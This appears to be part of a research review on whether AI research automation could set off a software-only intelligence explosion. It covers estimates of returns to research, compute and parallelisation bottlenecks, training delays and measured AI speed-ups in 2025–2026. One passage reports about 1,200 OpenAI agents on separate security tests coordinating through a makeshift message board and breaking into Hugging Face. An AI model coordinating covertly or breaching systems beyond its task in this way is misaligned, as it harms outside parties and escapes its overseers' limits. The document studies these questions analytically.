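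For four other fields, they had only one number each, the average rate of progress over several years. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. They measured effort by counting the different authors who had published relevant papers.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | Computation needed to play at a given level |
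| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints | 1.1 | Speed of the software |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Computation needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of experience needed for training |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | Speed of the software |

For comparison, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimate r at about 0.25 for the US economy as a whole, so software research seems to give unusually good returns.

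Epoch AI gives the most weight to Stockfish because its data are the best, and treats the result as weak evidence against an explosion. Eth and Davidson prefer the image-recognition estimate, whose 90 percent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, because image recognition, like current AI, relies on deep neural networks and the Stockfish results do not. They have a point about relevance, and Stockfish is also a poor guide to the returns to labour because the estimate counts tests, which use computing power as well as people's ideas. But the image-recognition estimate is based on much less information, and its range includes the value for Stockfish.

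Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise in 2025 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The intervals cover uncertainty within the statistical model and would be wider if they allowed for errors in the model itself.

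Eth and Davidson think r could be up to twice as high once it includes methods that improve a model after its main training, and perhaps twice as high again once it includes new abilities as well as lower costs. This raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments and the AI researchers in their scenario would not. They see a 30 to 60 percent chance that software alone would produce an intelligence explosion if the stock of chips stayed fixed and people did nothing to prevent it.

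### Tenfold faster in seventeen months

Chan and colleagues turned these estimates into a timetable. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Then:

1. λ − β is 0.39, so each doubling of software raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31.
2. Each doubling therefore takes 76 percent as long as the last.
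3. The pace is ten times as high after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings, which they round up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for efficiency in training.

Nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, software is about 500 times better than at the start, and a year of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks. On these assumptions, the equation reaches infinity two months later, so no one should trust it much beyond the tenfold mark.

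The calculation starts from today's pace, so it assumes that replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers would not immediately speed up progress. If automation made the first doubling eight times as fast, every later doubling would also be eight times as fast, and all nine together would take about two months.

A λ of 1.40 is strange, however, because it means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. A larger field might benefit from specialisation and shared tools, but for λ to exceed 1, these benefits would have to outweigh the duplication.

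There are two more likely explanations. One is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so the estimate attributes to researchers progress that came from more chips. The other is that the data can't separate λ from β. When software and effort both grow at steady rates, the growth equation fixes only the ratio of the two exponents. A λ of 0.70 and a β of 0.505 fit such data exactly as well as 1.40 and 1.01, since both pairs give the same r. The separate values then depend largely on the statistical model's starting assumptions.

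That would not matter if the timetable depended only on r, but each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how sharply. The following table repeats the calculation with a λ of 0.60, a value that Davidson has used elsewhere, and with the Stockfish estimate of r:

| r | λ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
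|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times as fast |
| 1.39 | 0.60 | 89% | 27 months | 2.8 times as fast |
| 1 | Any | 100% | 41 months | The same |
| 0.83 | 0.60 | 109% | 58 months | A little under half |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 122% | 102 months | A sixth |

With the lower λ and the same r, progress still accelerates, but its pace takes about 37 months to rise tenfold, and software has to become roughly a million times better in that time instead of a few hundred times. Software may well reach some physical or practical limit first. The claim that r is above 1 is already uncertain, and the 17-month figure is considerably less certain because it also depends on a λ that is hard to believe.

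### How quick and how big

A growth equation with r above 1 leaves out both the moment of automation and any ceiling on growth. Davidson and Houlden included both in a simulation for *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which Forethought, Davidson's research group, published that August. They ran it many times, varying the initial speed-up, the returns to research, the distance to the ceiling and how much duplication reduces the value of extra labour.

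The simulation begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This provides 900 times as much labour, but progress speeds up far less because the researchers duplicate some of each other's work and share the same computing power for experiments. In a simple calculation with λ at 0.6 and labour and computing power equally important, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast causes no duplication, so it speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together, the two changes make progress 15 times as fast.

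Other methods gave similar answers. Five AI researchers estimated a 10-fold speed-up in software progress when they judged the total directly, and 28-fold when they judged its sources separately. In a different survey, researchers estimated how much they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power, and their answers implied a 21-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is below most of these estimates. One reason for caution is that weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

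They reached their estimate of r by adjusting the figure for image recognition:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI smarter, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Methods that improve models after their main training | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No larger machines for which to invent new algorithms | 1.7 |
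| Easy ideas that people will have used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment matters most. It assumes that doubling training efficiency is as useful as two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden settled on 2. If doubling training efficiency were only as useful as one doubling of researchers, and the other adjustments stayed in proportion, the final value of r would be about 0.6.

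They also made an estimate based only on the cost of running AI, ignoring any gains in intelligence. It puts r between 1 and 2, but leaves out the three reductions at the end of the table, which would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6. Davidson and Houlden's case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on smarter researchers being worth much more than additional researchers of the same ability. This is plausible, since few people would exchange one outstanding scientist for two average ones, but there is little evidence for the size of the effect.

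Because r is uncertain, the simulation draws it from a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought reports about a 60 percent chance that r starts above 1. That figure follows directly from the range and the shape of the distribution over it, so it reflects Davidson and Houlden's judgement rather than a finding of the simulation.

#### The ceiling

To estimate the ceiling, they compared AI with a human brain. A person's learning from birth to adulthood takes roughly 10^24 operations, and they assumed that training the first AI able to do all AI research would take 10^28. Training could therefore become 10,000 times more efficient (with a range of 100 to a million times) before it matched human learning.

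People are probably far from the limit as well. By the rules developers use for language models, a brain gets far too little experience for its size. It has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, at one a second. Experts also spend most of their lives learning things unrelated to their field, and brain cells can't share information as freely as parts of a computer program can. Davidson and Houlden guessed that improvements of this kind could make software another 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient. In total, software could become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient.

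They call this a massive remaining uncertainty, and much of it is guesswork. The largest historical gain in training efficiency they could find was about a hundredfold over three years. They lowered the top of their range because several of the listed advantages may be the same one under different names.

In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. When r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, a gain of roughly 70-fold, and progress then slows. Progress could instead stay fast until just below the ceiling, or slow much earlier, and no data show which is more realistic.

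#### The results

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year's worth means a year of overall AI progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software and computing power had each provided half of that progress. With computing power fixed, three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

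The first ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, and o3, a reasoning model, came three years after that, in 2025. In a software-only intelligence explosion, a similar advance would start from AI that already matches top researchers. For six years of progress, the simulation uses an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, which implies going from 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed to 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

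The first row of the table depends more on the initial speed-up than on the feedback loop. At the median values, each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. An eightfold speed-up, with no acceleration afterwards, would give eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of overall progress. The range for the initial speed-up gives a 60 percent chance that it is at least sixfold, which is enough for three years of overall progress if the pace then holds. That is almost the same as the 57 percent in the table. Much of the headline result therefore rests on guesses about the initial speed-up, and a reader could accept that much while doubting that r is above 1.

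Ten years of progress in one year is much less likely because it usually requires a high r and a distant ceiling as well as a large initial speed-up.

The speed-up may also arrive gradually, as companies automate more of the research. In a version where it builds up over five years, the chance of compressing ten years of progress into one rises from 18 to 32 percent. Because that version starts earlier, Davidson and Houlden also gave it a higher r and a more distant ceiling, which they suspected explain the increase.

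Davidson and Houlden did not expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI found a completely new approach or the ceiling was about 30 orders of magnitude away. They therefore forecast progress much faster than anything in the history of AI but slower than foom. They described the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The simulation is most useful for showing which guesses most affect the results.

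### What the estimates of r leave out

Most estimates of r measure research effort by counting authors. Only the growth in their number matters, so the count can miss most researchers and still give the right growth rate if the number of missing researchers grows equally fast. Borrowing between fields complicates this. The Transformer, for example, relies on shortcuts between layers that came from image recognition, so a count of language researchers leaves out some of the people who made it possible.

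Suppose efficiency doubles every 9 months. If the number of authors in the field also doubles every 9 months, r is 1. But if total research effort, including neighbouring fields, doubles only every 18 months, r is 2, and if it doubles every 6 months, r is 0.67. Chan and colleagues conclude that an estimate of r based on author counts could be too high or too low. Counting authors also treats a student's first paper and the work of a large company team as similar amounts of labour.

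A second weakness is that the equation uses efficiency as a proxy for intelligence. It describes a workforce that grows, while people who worry about an intelligence explosion mostly imagine one that gets smarter. No number of GPT-2 copies would make a good research team. The usual estimates of r could therefore be too low, because a more capable researcher can solve problems that many weaker ones can't. But there is no accepted scale of intelligence, and on some scales AI has improved much more slowly than its efficiency has, so each doubling of research effort has produced a smaller gain.

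The published efficiency figures for image recognition and language models measure the computation needed to train AI, not to run it. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency brings only a two- to fourfold gain in running efficiency. Eth and Davidson found that the two rates were closer in OpenAI's data on image recognition, where the computation needed halved every 16 months for training and every 15 months for running.

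The most serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the period the data cover. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers came from larger experiments and from inventions such as the Transformer, whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues say that this makes the estimates of r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. The bias could be large enough to change the answer. An r of 1.9 calculated with a halving time of 8.4 months would fall to about 0.6 with the 28 months that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for very small training runs of a fixed size.

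Davidson and Houlden's reductions for fixed hardware address the same problem, but they had to choose how large to make them. They based one on a comparison of two estimates for image recognition, with halving times of 9 and 16 months, which differ in method as well as in how they treat scale. A direct measurement would require a period in which research labour grew quickly and computing power did not, and deep learning has had no such period.

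## Limits from computing power, parallel work and training time

Without such a period to study, the argument about a fixed stock of chips relies on models and indirect evidence. It is one of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion, along with the objections that a company may be unable to divide research among millions of AI workers and that each new AI model takes months to train. A shortage of chips or an inability to divide the work could stop software progress from accelerating at all. Training time would mostly spread the acceleration over a longer period and change its shape.

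One argument for a limit from chips is that researchers rarely know whether an idea will work until they test it, and tests take chips. Millions of AI researchers might choose and run experiments better than people do, but eventually they would be making the best possible use of the chips they had. Progress would then slow down, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* added in 2025 that the top laboratories were short of chips and unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of them to AI researchers. That forecast depends on companies' choices, which competition can change. Economists have a standard formula for how far a shortage of chips would hold those researchers back.

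### A ceiling on the pace of research

The formula is called a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is the amount of research labour and Y is the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today, and the two halves mean that chips and labour start out equally important. The exponent ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily labour can replace chips. If K stays at 1 while labour grows, the pace of progress becomes:

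| Research labour, compared with today | Pace if σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | Pace if σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Pace if σ = 1 (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

With an elasticity of 0.71, a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 4.9 times as fast, and another thousandfold increase raises that to only 5.6. The speed-up is limited because, when ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour (L) grows, leaving only the term for chips.

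Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, quotes Epoch AI's use of this formula. Epoch AI took an elasticity of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing as an example, and concluded that a software-only explosion would then fizzle out before software had become ten times as efficient. Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but a rough calculation gives something similar. If each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, then even with unlimited labour, progress starts at 5.7 times today's pace and slows by a third with each doubling. It returns to today's pace after about four doublings, when software is roughly 20 times as efficient.

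### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Manufacturing estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital often rely on data in which the ratio of the two changes only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Most of the estimates also measure effects within a year or so. Over longer periods, economists find elasticities closer to 1, perhaps because firms invent production methods that suit the inputs they have, as Charles Jones has suggested. People may need years or decades to make such changes, but AI researchers that think much faster might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

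The economic estimates also leave out workers who become smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess, six times faster, exceeds the 5.7-fold ceiling without any added workers, though the sample is small.

Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible for AI research because AI researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and speed up every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He also points out that AI can keep improving if even one route to better AI avoids the shortage of chips. If large experiments are too expensive, for example, researchers might still improve the tools around existing models.

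Chan and colleagues suggest imagining that a company had only a tenth of its researchers. Its progress would probably slow dramatically, so it seems odd that ten times as many researchers would help so little. The formula allows both. With an elasticity of 0.71, a tenth of the labour gives about a quarter of the pace, while ten times the labour gives 2.4 times the pace. But it would be quite a coincidence if extra labour stopped helping much at close to the number of researchers that AI companies employ today.

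Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He says the choice within this range makes little difference early in an explosion, but in the table above, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies the pace by 10 at an elasticity of 0.83 and by 32 at 1. He tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

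### How unevenly chips and labour have grown

The history of AI research is also hard to reconcile with a low elasticity. By a rough estimate, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012, while research labour has grown perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were equally important in 2012 and the elasticity was 0.71, chips would now be so plentiful compared with researchers that 10 percent more chips would speed up progress by only about 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Companies would then be spending nearly all their research money on people, but in fact they spend enormous sums on chips and still want more.

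The result for the past is equally strange. If chips and labour are equally important now, additional researchers would have been almost worthless in 2012, because there were so few chips for them to use.

But this argument treats all computing power alike. An experiment large enough to be informative in 2012 may reveal little about a model that takes millions of times as much computation to train. If experiments must be a certain fraction of the size of the largest training runs, researchers can run about as many as before, or fewer, and the hundred-million-fold increase mostly disappears.

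### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies actually bought. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of chips and people for its research, then

ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/c) + constant

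where K is research computing power, H is the number of employees, w is their pay and c is the price of computing power. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay. A company that responds by using ten times as much of it per employee has an elasticity of 1. If it only doubles the amount, the elasticity is 0.3, which suggests that chips are a poor replacement for people.

They first applied this equation to computing power as such. Then they replaced it with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest training runs. They also repeated both versions with different samples and methods:

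| Data or method | Elasticity with raw computing power | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimate of the elasticity is −0.10, a value impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

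The two versions disagree because one uses the price of raw computing power and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Raw computing power became much cheaper relative to pay, and companies spent a growing share of their research money on it, as they would if chips could easily replace people. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew so fast, but companies still spent more on them, as they would if experiments were essential.

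The difference matters because, with a fixed stock of chips, the elasticity determines what software progress needs in order to accelerate. If the elasticity is above 1, r, the returns to research effort, only has to be above 1. If it is exactly 1 and the two inputs are equally important, r has to be above 2. If it is below 1, software progress can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI.

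Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give similar results, but the 0.89 in the raw-computing column is below 1, which would reverse the conclusion. The estimate for frontier experiments has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts the same figures for training computation on both sides of the equation, which may explain much of its very close fit to the data.

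There is still some reason to prefer the second version. Adjusting for the size of training runs made an enormous difference, and it should have made none if the first version were correct.

### Do experiments have to grow with the frontier?

Better software reduces the computing power needed to run experiments as well as AI researchers. Davidson considers this a serious flaw in the original objection, because neither input stays fixed. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress whatever the elasticity, so acceleration would again require only that r be above 1.

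But suppose a company can afford 30 experiments, each using 1 percent of the computing power of its largest training run. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run 60 experiments on models as capable as the old ones. If it instead uses the improvement to make its largest model better, and still needs experiments at 1 percent of that model's scale, it can still run only 30.

Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of computing power. If those experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This is good evidence that they are not strictly required, though the leading companies may each have run as many large experiments as before. Gundlach and colleagues also found that an invention like the Transformer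 can look unremarkable in a small test and show most of its value at large scale.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and better methods might let them extrapolate more. A company could also stop improving its largest model for a while and use every gain in efficiency to run more AI researchers and more experiments at the same level of capability. That would postpone the problem, perhaps for long enough to find a better way to extrapolate.

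Better judgement about which experiments to run, which AI researchers call research taste, would help in either case. *TasteVal* (2026), a study comparing the taste of AI systems with that of human experts, estimates that the amount of experimental computing power a model's judgement is worth doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. In the AI Futures Model, a computer model of AI takeoff, replacing a doubling every 8 points or so with this estimate raises from 51 to 88 percent the share of simulations in which better taste is enough for progress to accelerate. The calculation assumes that taste keeps improving at the same rate throughout the forecast. If it does, a fixed stock of chips would yield more progress every year, even without more experiments.

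The formula's ceiling also applies only while the stock of chips is fixed, and doubling the chips would double the ceiling. A low elasticity could therefore stop a software-only explosion but still allow a slower one, at a pace that depends on how fast companies can build data centres.

### How many researchers can work at once

Two teams that discover the same algorithm add no more than one team would, whereas two factories making the same product double the output. The research equation allows for some duplication through λ, the exponent on research labour, but it sets no upper limit on how fast progress can go as researchers are added. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take about two hours. With a billion times as many, it would take about two minutes.

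Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. He gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers using today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, usually over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them test more ideas at the same time.

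Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing, coordinating and combining their work. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is one example of this technology.

An invented example shows what this does to the feedback loop. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles whenever software does, and each doubling of software takes 1.5 times as much work as the last:

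| Increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, per software doubling | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 75% | The same explosion as in the standard model |
| 1.7-fold | 88% | A slower explosion |
| 1.5-fold | 100% | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.3-fold | 115% | Progress slows down |

The first three rows correspond to the cases that Trammell distinguishes. In the third, automation may still make progress much faster than it is today, but progress does not keep accelerating.

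In Trammell's model, a historical r below 1 still rules out a software-only explosion, but an r above 1 is no longer enough for one. Trammell thinks that in the past, research was usually short of researchers and money, and that the tools for coordinating them improved fast enough to keep up. If so, the historical data contain little information about the ceiling. An AI company could go from thousands of researchers to the equivalent of millions, and double that number every few months, so it might reach a ceiling that no human organisation has come near.

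AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and all the copies can share code and experimental results. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI teams are currently much less varied than human ones, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied.

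Large groups of agents can already coordinate to some extent. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, communicated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Their coordination is impressive given that they had no tools built for it, but dividing up the work of one break-in is much easier than finding a million different research projects worth doing.

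Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. Researchers could see how many agents can work together before they begin to duplicate one another's work, and how far better coordination tools raise that number. Until somebody does this at scale, there is little basis for choosing a row of the table. Limits on parallel work affect only the benefit of having more researchers, so they would do less to hold back a company whose AI researchers were getting smarter.

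### Growth in steps

More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but some of the work cannot be divided because each experiment contains calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. Ord examines what such delays mean for an intelligence explosion. He uses "generation time" to mean the time one round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the improved system it helps to make.

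The growth equation has no generation time, because it treats every improvement as taking effect immediately. With p = 2 and k = 1, it is dA/dt = A². The step-by-step version is

new A = old A + T·(old A)²

where T is the generation time. If A starts at 1 and time is in years, the two versions give:

| Time | Continuous growth | One step every three months | One step a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
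| 9 months | 4 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 1 year | Infinite | 3.7 | 2 |
| 2 years | – | 3,200 | 6 |
| 3 years | – | About 10^47 | 42 |

Both step-by-step versions grow faster than any exponential, but neither ever reaches infinity. However steeply the gains rise, only finitely many steps happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

To reach infinity, the steps themselves have to get shorter. Ord proves that a process of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, it meets two conditions:

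1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many steps fit into a limited period.
2. The gains add up to an infinite total.

Solomonoff's example, in which each step takes half as long as the last, meets the first condition, but Moravec's first series, in which the nth step takes 1/n as long as the first, does not.

However much a system gains at each step, it cannot reach infinity in finite time if its steps shorten too slowly. Ord gives the example of a system that multiplies A by 2^A at every step but never reaches infinity, because the length of its steps falls only as 1/n. Another system adds only 1/n to A at the nth step, but it does reach infinity because its steps shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. Its first million steps raise A by only about 14.

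The theorem is less reassuring about the speed of AI progress than it sounds. In the table, the version with a step every three months is still finite after three years, but it has reached 10^47, far beyond any plausible ceiling. A real process would be slower because there is a limit on how much each step can achieve. To get past 3,200 on schedule, the software would have to improve 800-fold in the next three months. A shortage of chips for experiments could easily prevent such a gain, so the length of a step matters most in combination with the other limits.

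The result is more useful as a warning about interpreting data. Suppose an AI company's software improves by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after that. If the pattern continued, the software would be about 300 times better after a year, but its quality would never reach infinity. In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, so someone using it would wrongly predict one here. Ord adds that no finite record can show whether a singularity is coming without strong assumptions about the equation, because the outcome depends on the entire course of growth.

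### When the steps stop getting shorter

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. An AI may need only seconds to redesign a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. But fast loops like this one cover a small part of what makes AI better at research, and their gains should run out quickly if nothing else changes. Improving the main training process takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

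Suppose each round of improvement makes a company's software 1.5 times as good. The first round takes six months, and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before. With no lower limit on a round's length, infinitely many rounds would fit into 30 months. If no round can take less than one month, the company has completed 13 rounds after 30 months, and its software is about 195 times as good as at the start. From then on it improves at a steady exponential rate, though still 130-fold a year.

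In Ord's rough forecast, growth starts out exponential while people do the research, then speeds up as AI shortens each round. It settles into a faster exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and levels off as the software approaches some ceiling. The minimum generation time removes the singularity and ends the acceleration, but society might notice little difference. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no acceleration afterwards, a decade of progress would happen every year.

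### Training runs that take months

Training is probably the longest unavoidable delay for software. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more. If every new generation of AI researchers has to wait for one, a software-only explosion might never start.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, argues that retraining would delay acceleration but not prevent it. Suppose that without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, the company also has to halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time rather than a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after six software doublings, a delay of about 20 percent.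 If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, two are now needed, so retraining slows the most extreme scenarios the most.

Davidson's spreadsheet models give much longer delays. They begin when AI has just taken over all the research, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in 2025, and count the months until the equations reach infinity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
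|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The delays are longer because training runs are still as long as today's when the explosion begins. In the 20 percent estimate, the company has already been shortening its runs for years as AI took over more of the research. Retraining therefore delays a sudden takeoff more than a gradual one. Davidson concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months was unlikely unless training runs became shorter beforehand or companies found large improvements that needed no retraining.

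The models can still reach infinity because they assume continuous retraining. By Ord's theorem, a company that trained one AI system after another would reach infinity only if the length of its training runs shrank towards zero fast enough. The figures are better read as the time until progress becomes too fast for the models to describe.

There are several ways to shorten the wait for training. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving the same model through further training instead of starting from scratch. Better tools and more efficient ways of running a model can also take effect without a new training run. While one model is training, researchers can work on the software for the next.

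The most direct method is to make training more efficient. If efficiency rises tenfold in a year, a company could train a model as capable as last year's in nine days instead of 90, or keep the 90-day run and get a much better model, but it can't have the full benefit of both. Shorter runs also require dividing the calculations among more chips or doing fewer of them one after another, and Davidson says retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if this proves difficult. Nobody has direct evidence on how much any of these methods can shorten training.

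## Measured effects of AI on AI research, 2025–2026

Most models of a software-only explosion begin when AI can do all the research. By 2026 the leading companies had automated part of it, with AI agents writing most of the code while people still chose what to work on. Several groups tried to measure how much this helped. Their figures range from a slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up, largely because the groups measured different things. An agent can finish a task quickly without making the person who assigned it much more productive, and more productive researchers don't necessarily make AI improve much faster.

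### Trials, surveys and research tasks

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a trial with 16 open-source developers, randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer on those tasks, yet believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. METR researcher Thomas Kwa thinks inexperience with AI explains part of the slowdown. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but the mistaken belief still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own productivity.

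METR began a follow-up experiment in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that the results were unreliable because developers were often unwilling to do tasks without AI, and that it was changing the design. The comparison leaves out tasks that developers refuse to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so a result from the remaining ones would underestimate how much it helps.

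A survey avoids that problem but again depends on people's own estimates. In May, METR (2026) reported that the median respondent thought AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 and their speed by a factor of 3. Asked the same question about different dates, respondents gave 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers roughly the period when the trial found a slowdown, though the people and tasks were different. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

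Doing a whole research project is harder than helping with one. In the 2026 "shadow evaluations", AI agents wrote two papers on questions from human researchers' own work, and those researchers rejected both. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the researchers who judged them knew the questions unusually well.

### Time horizons

The usual measure of what an agent can do alone is its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. To find it, METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests a model on the same tasks.

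Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, traces the rise through the company's Claude models. Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. The doubling time had fallen from seven months to about four. METR was running out of long enough tasks by the time it tested Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model that spring, so it could say only that the model's horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

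METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

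AI models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that judgement is harder to train, since it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real research.

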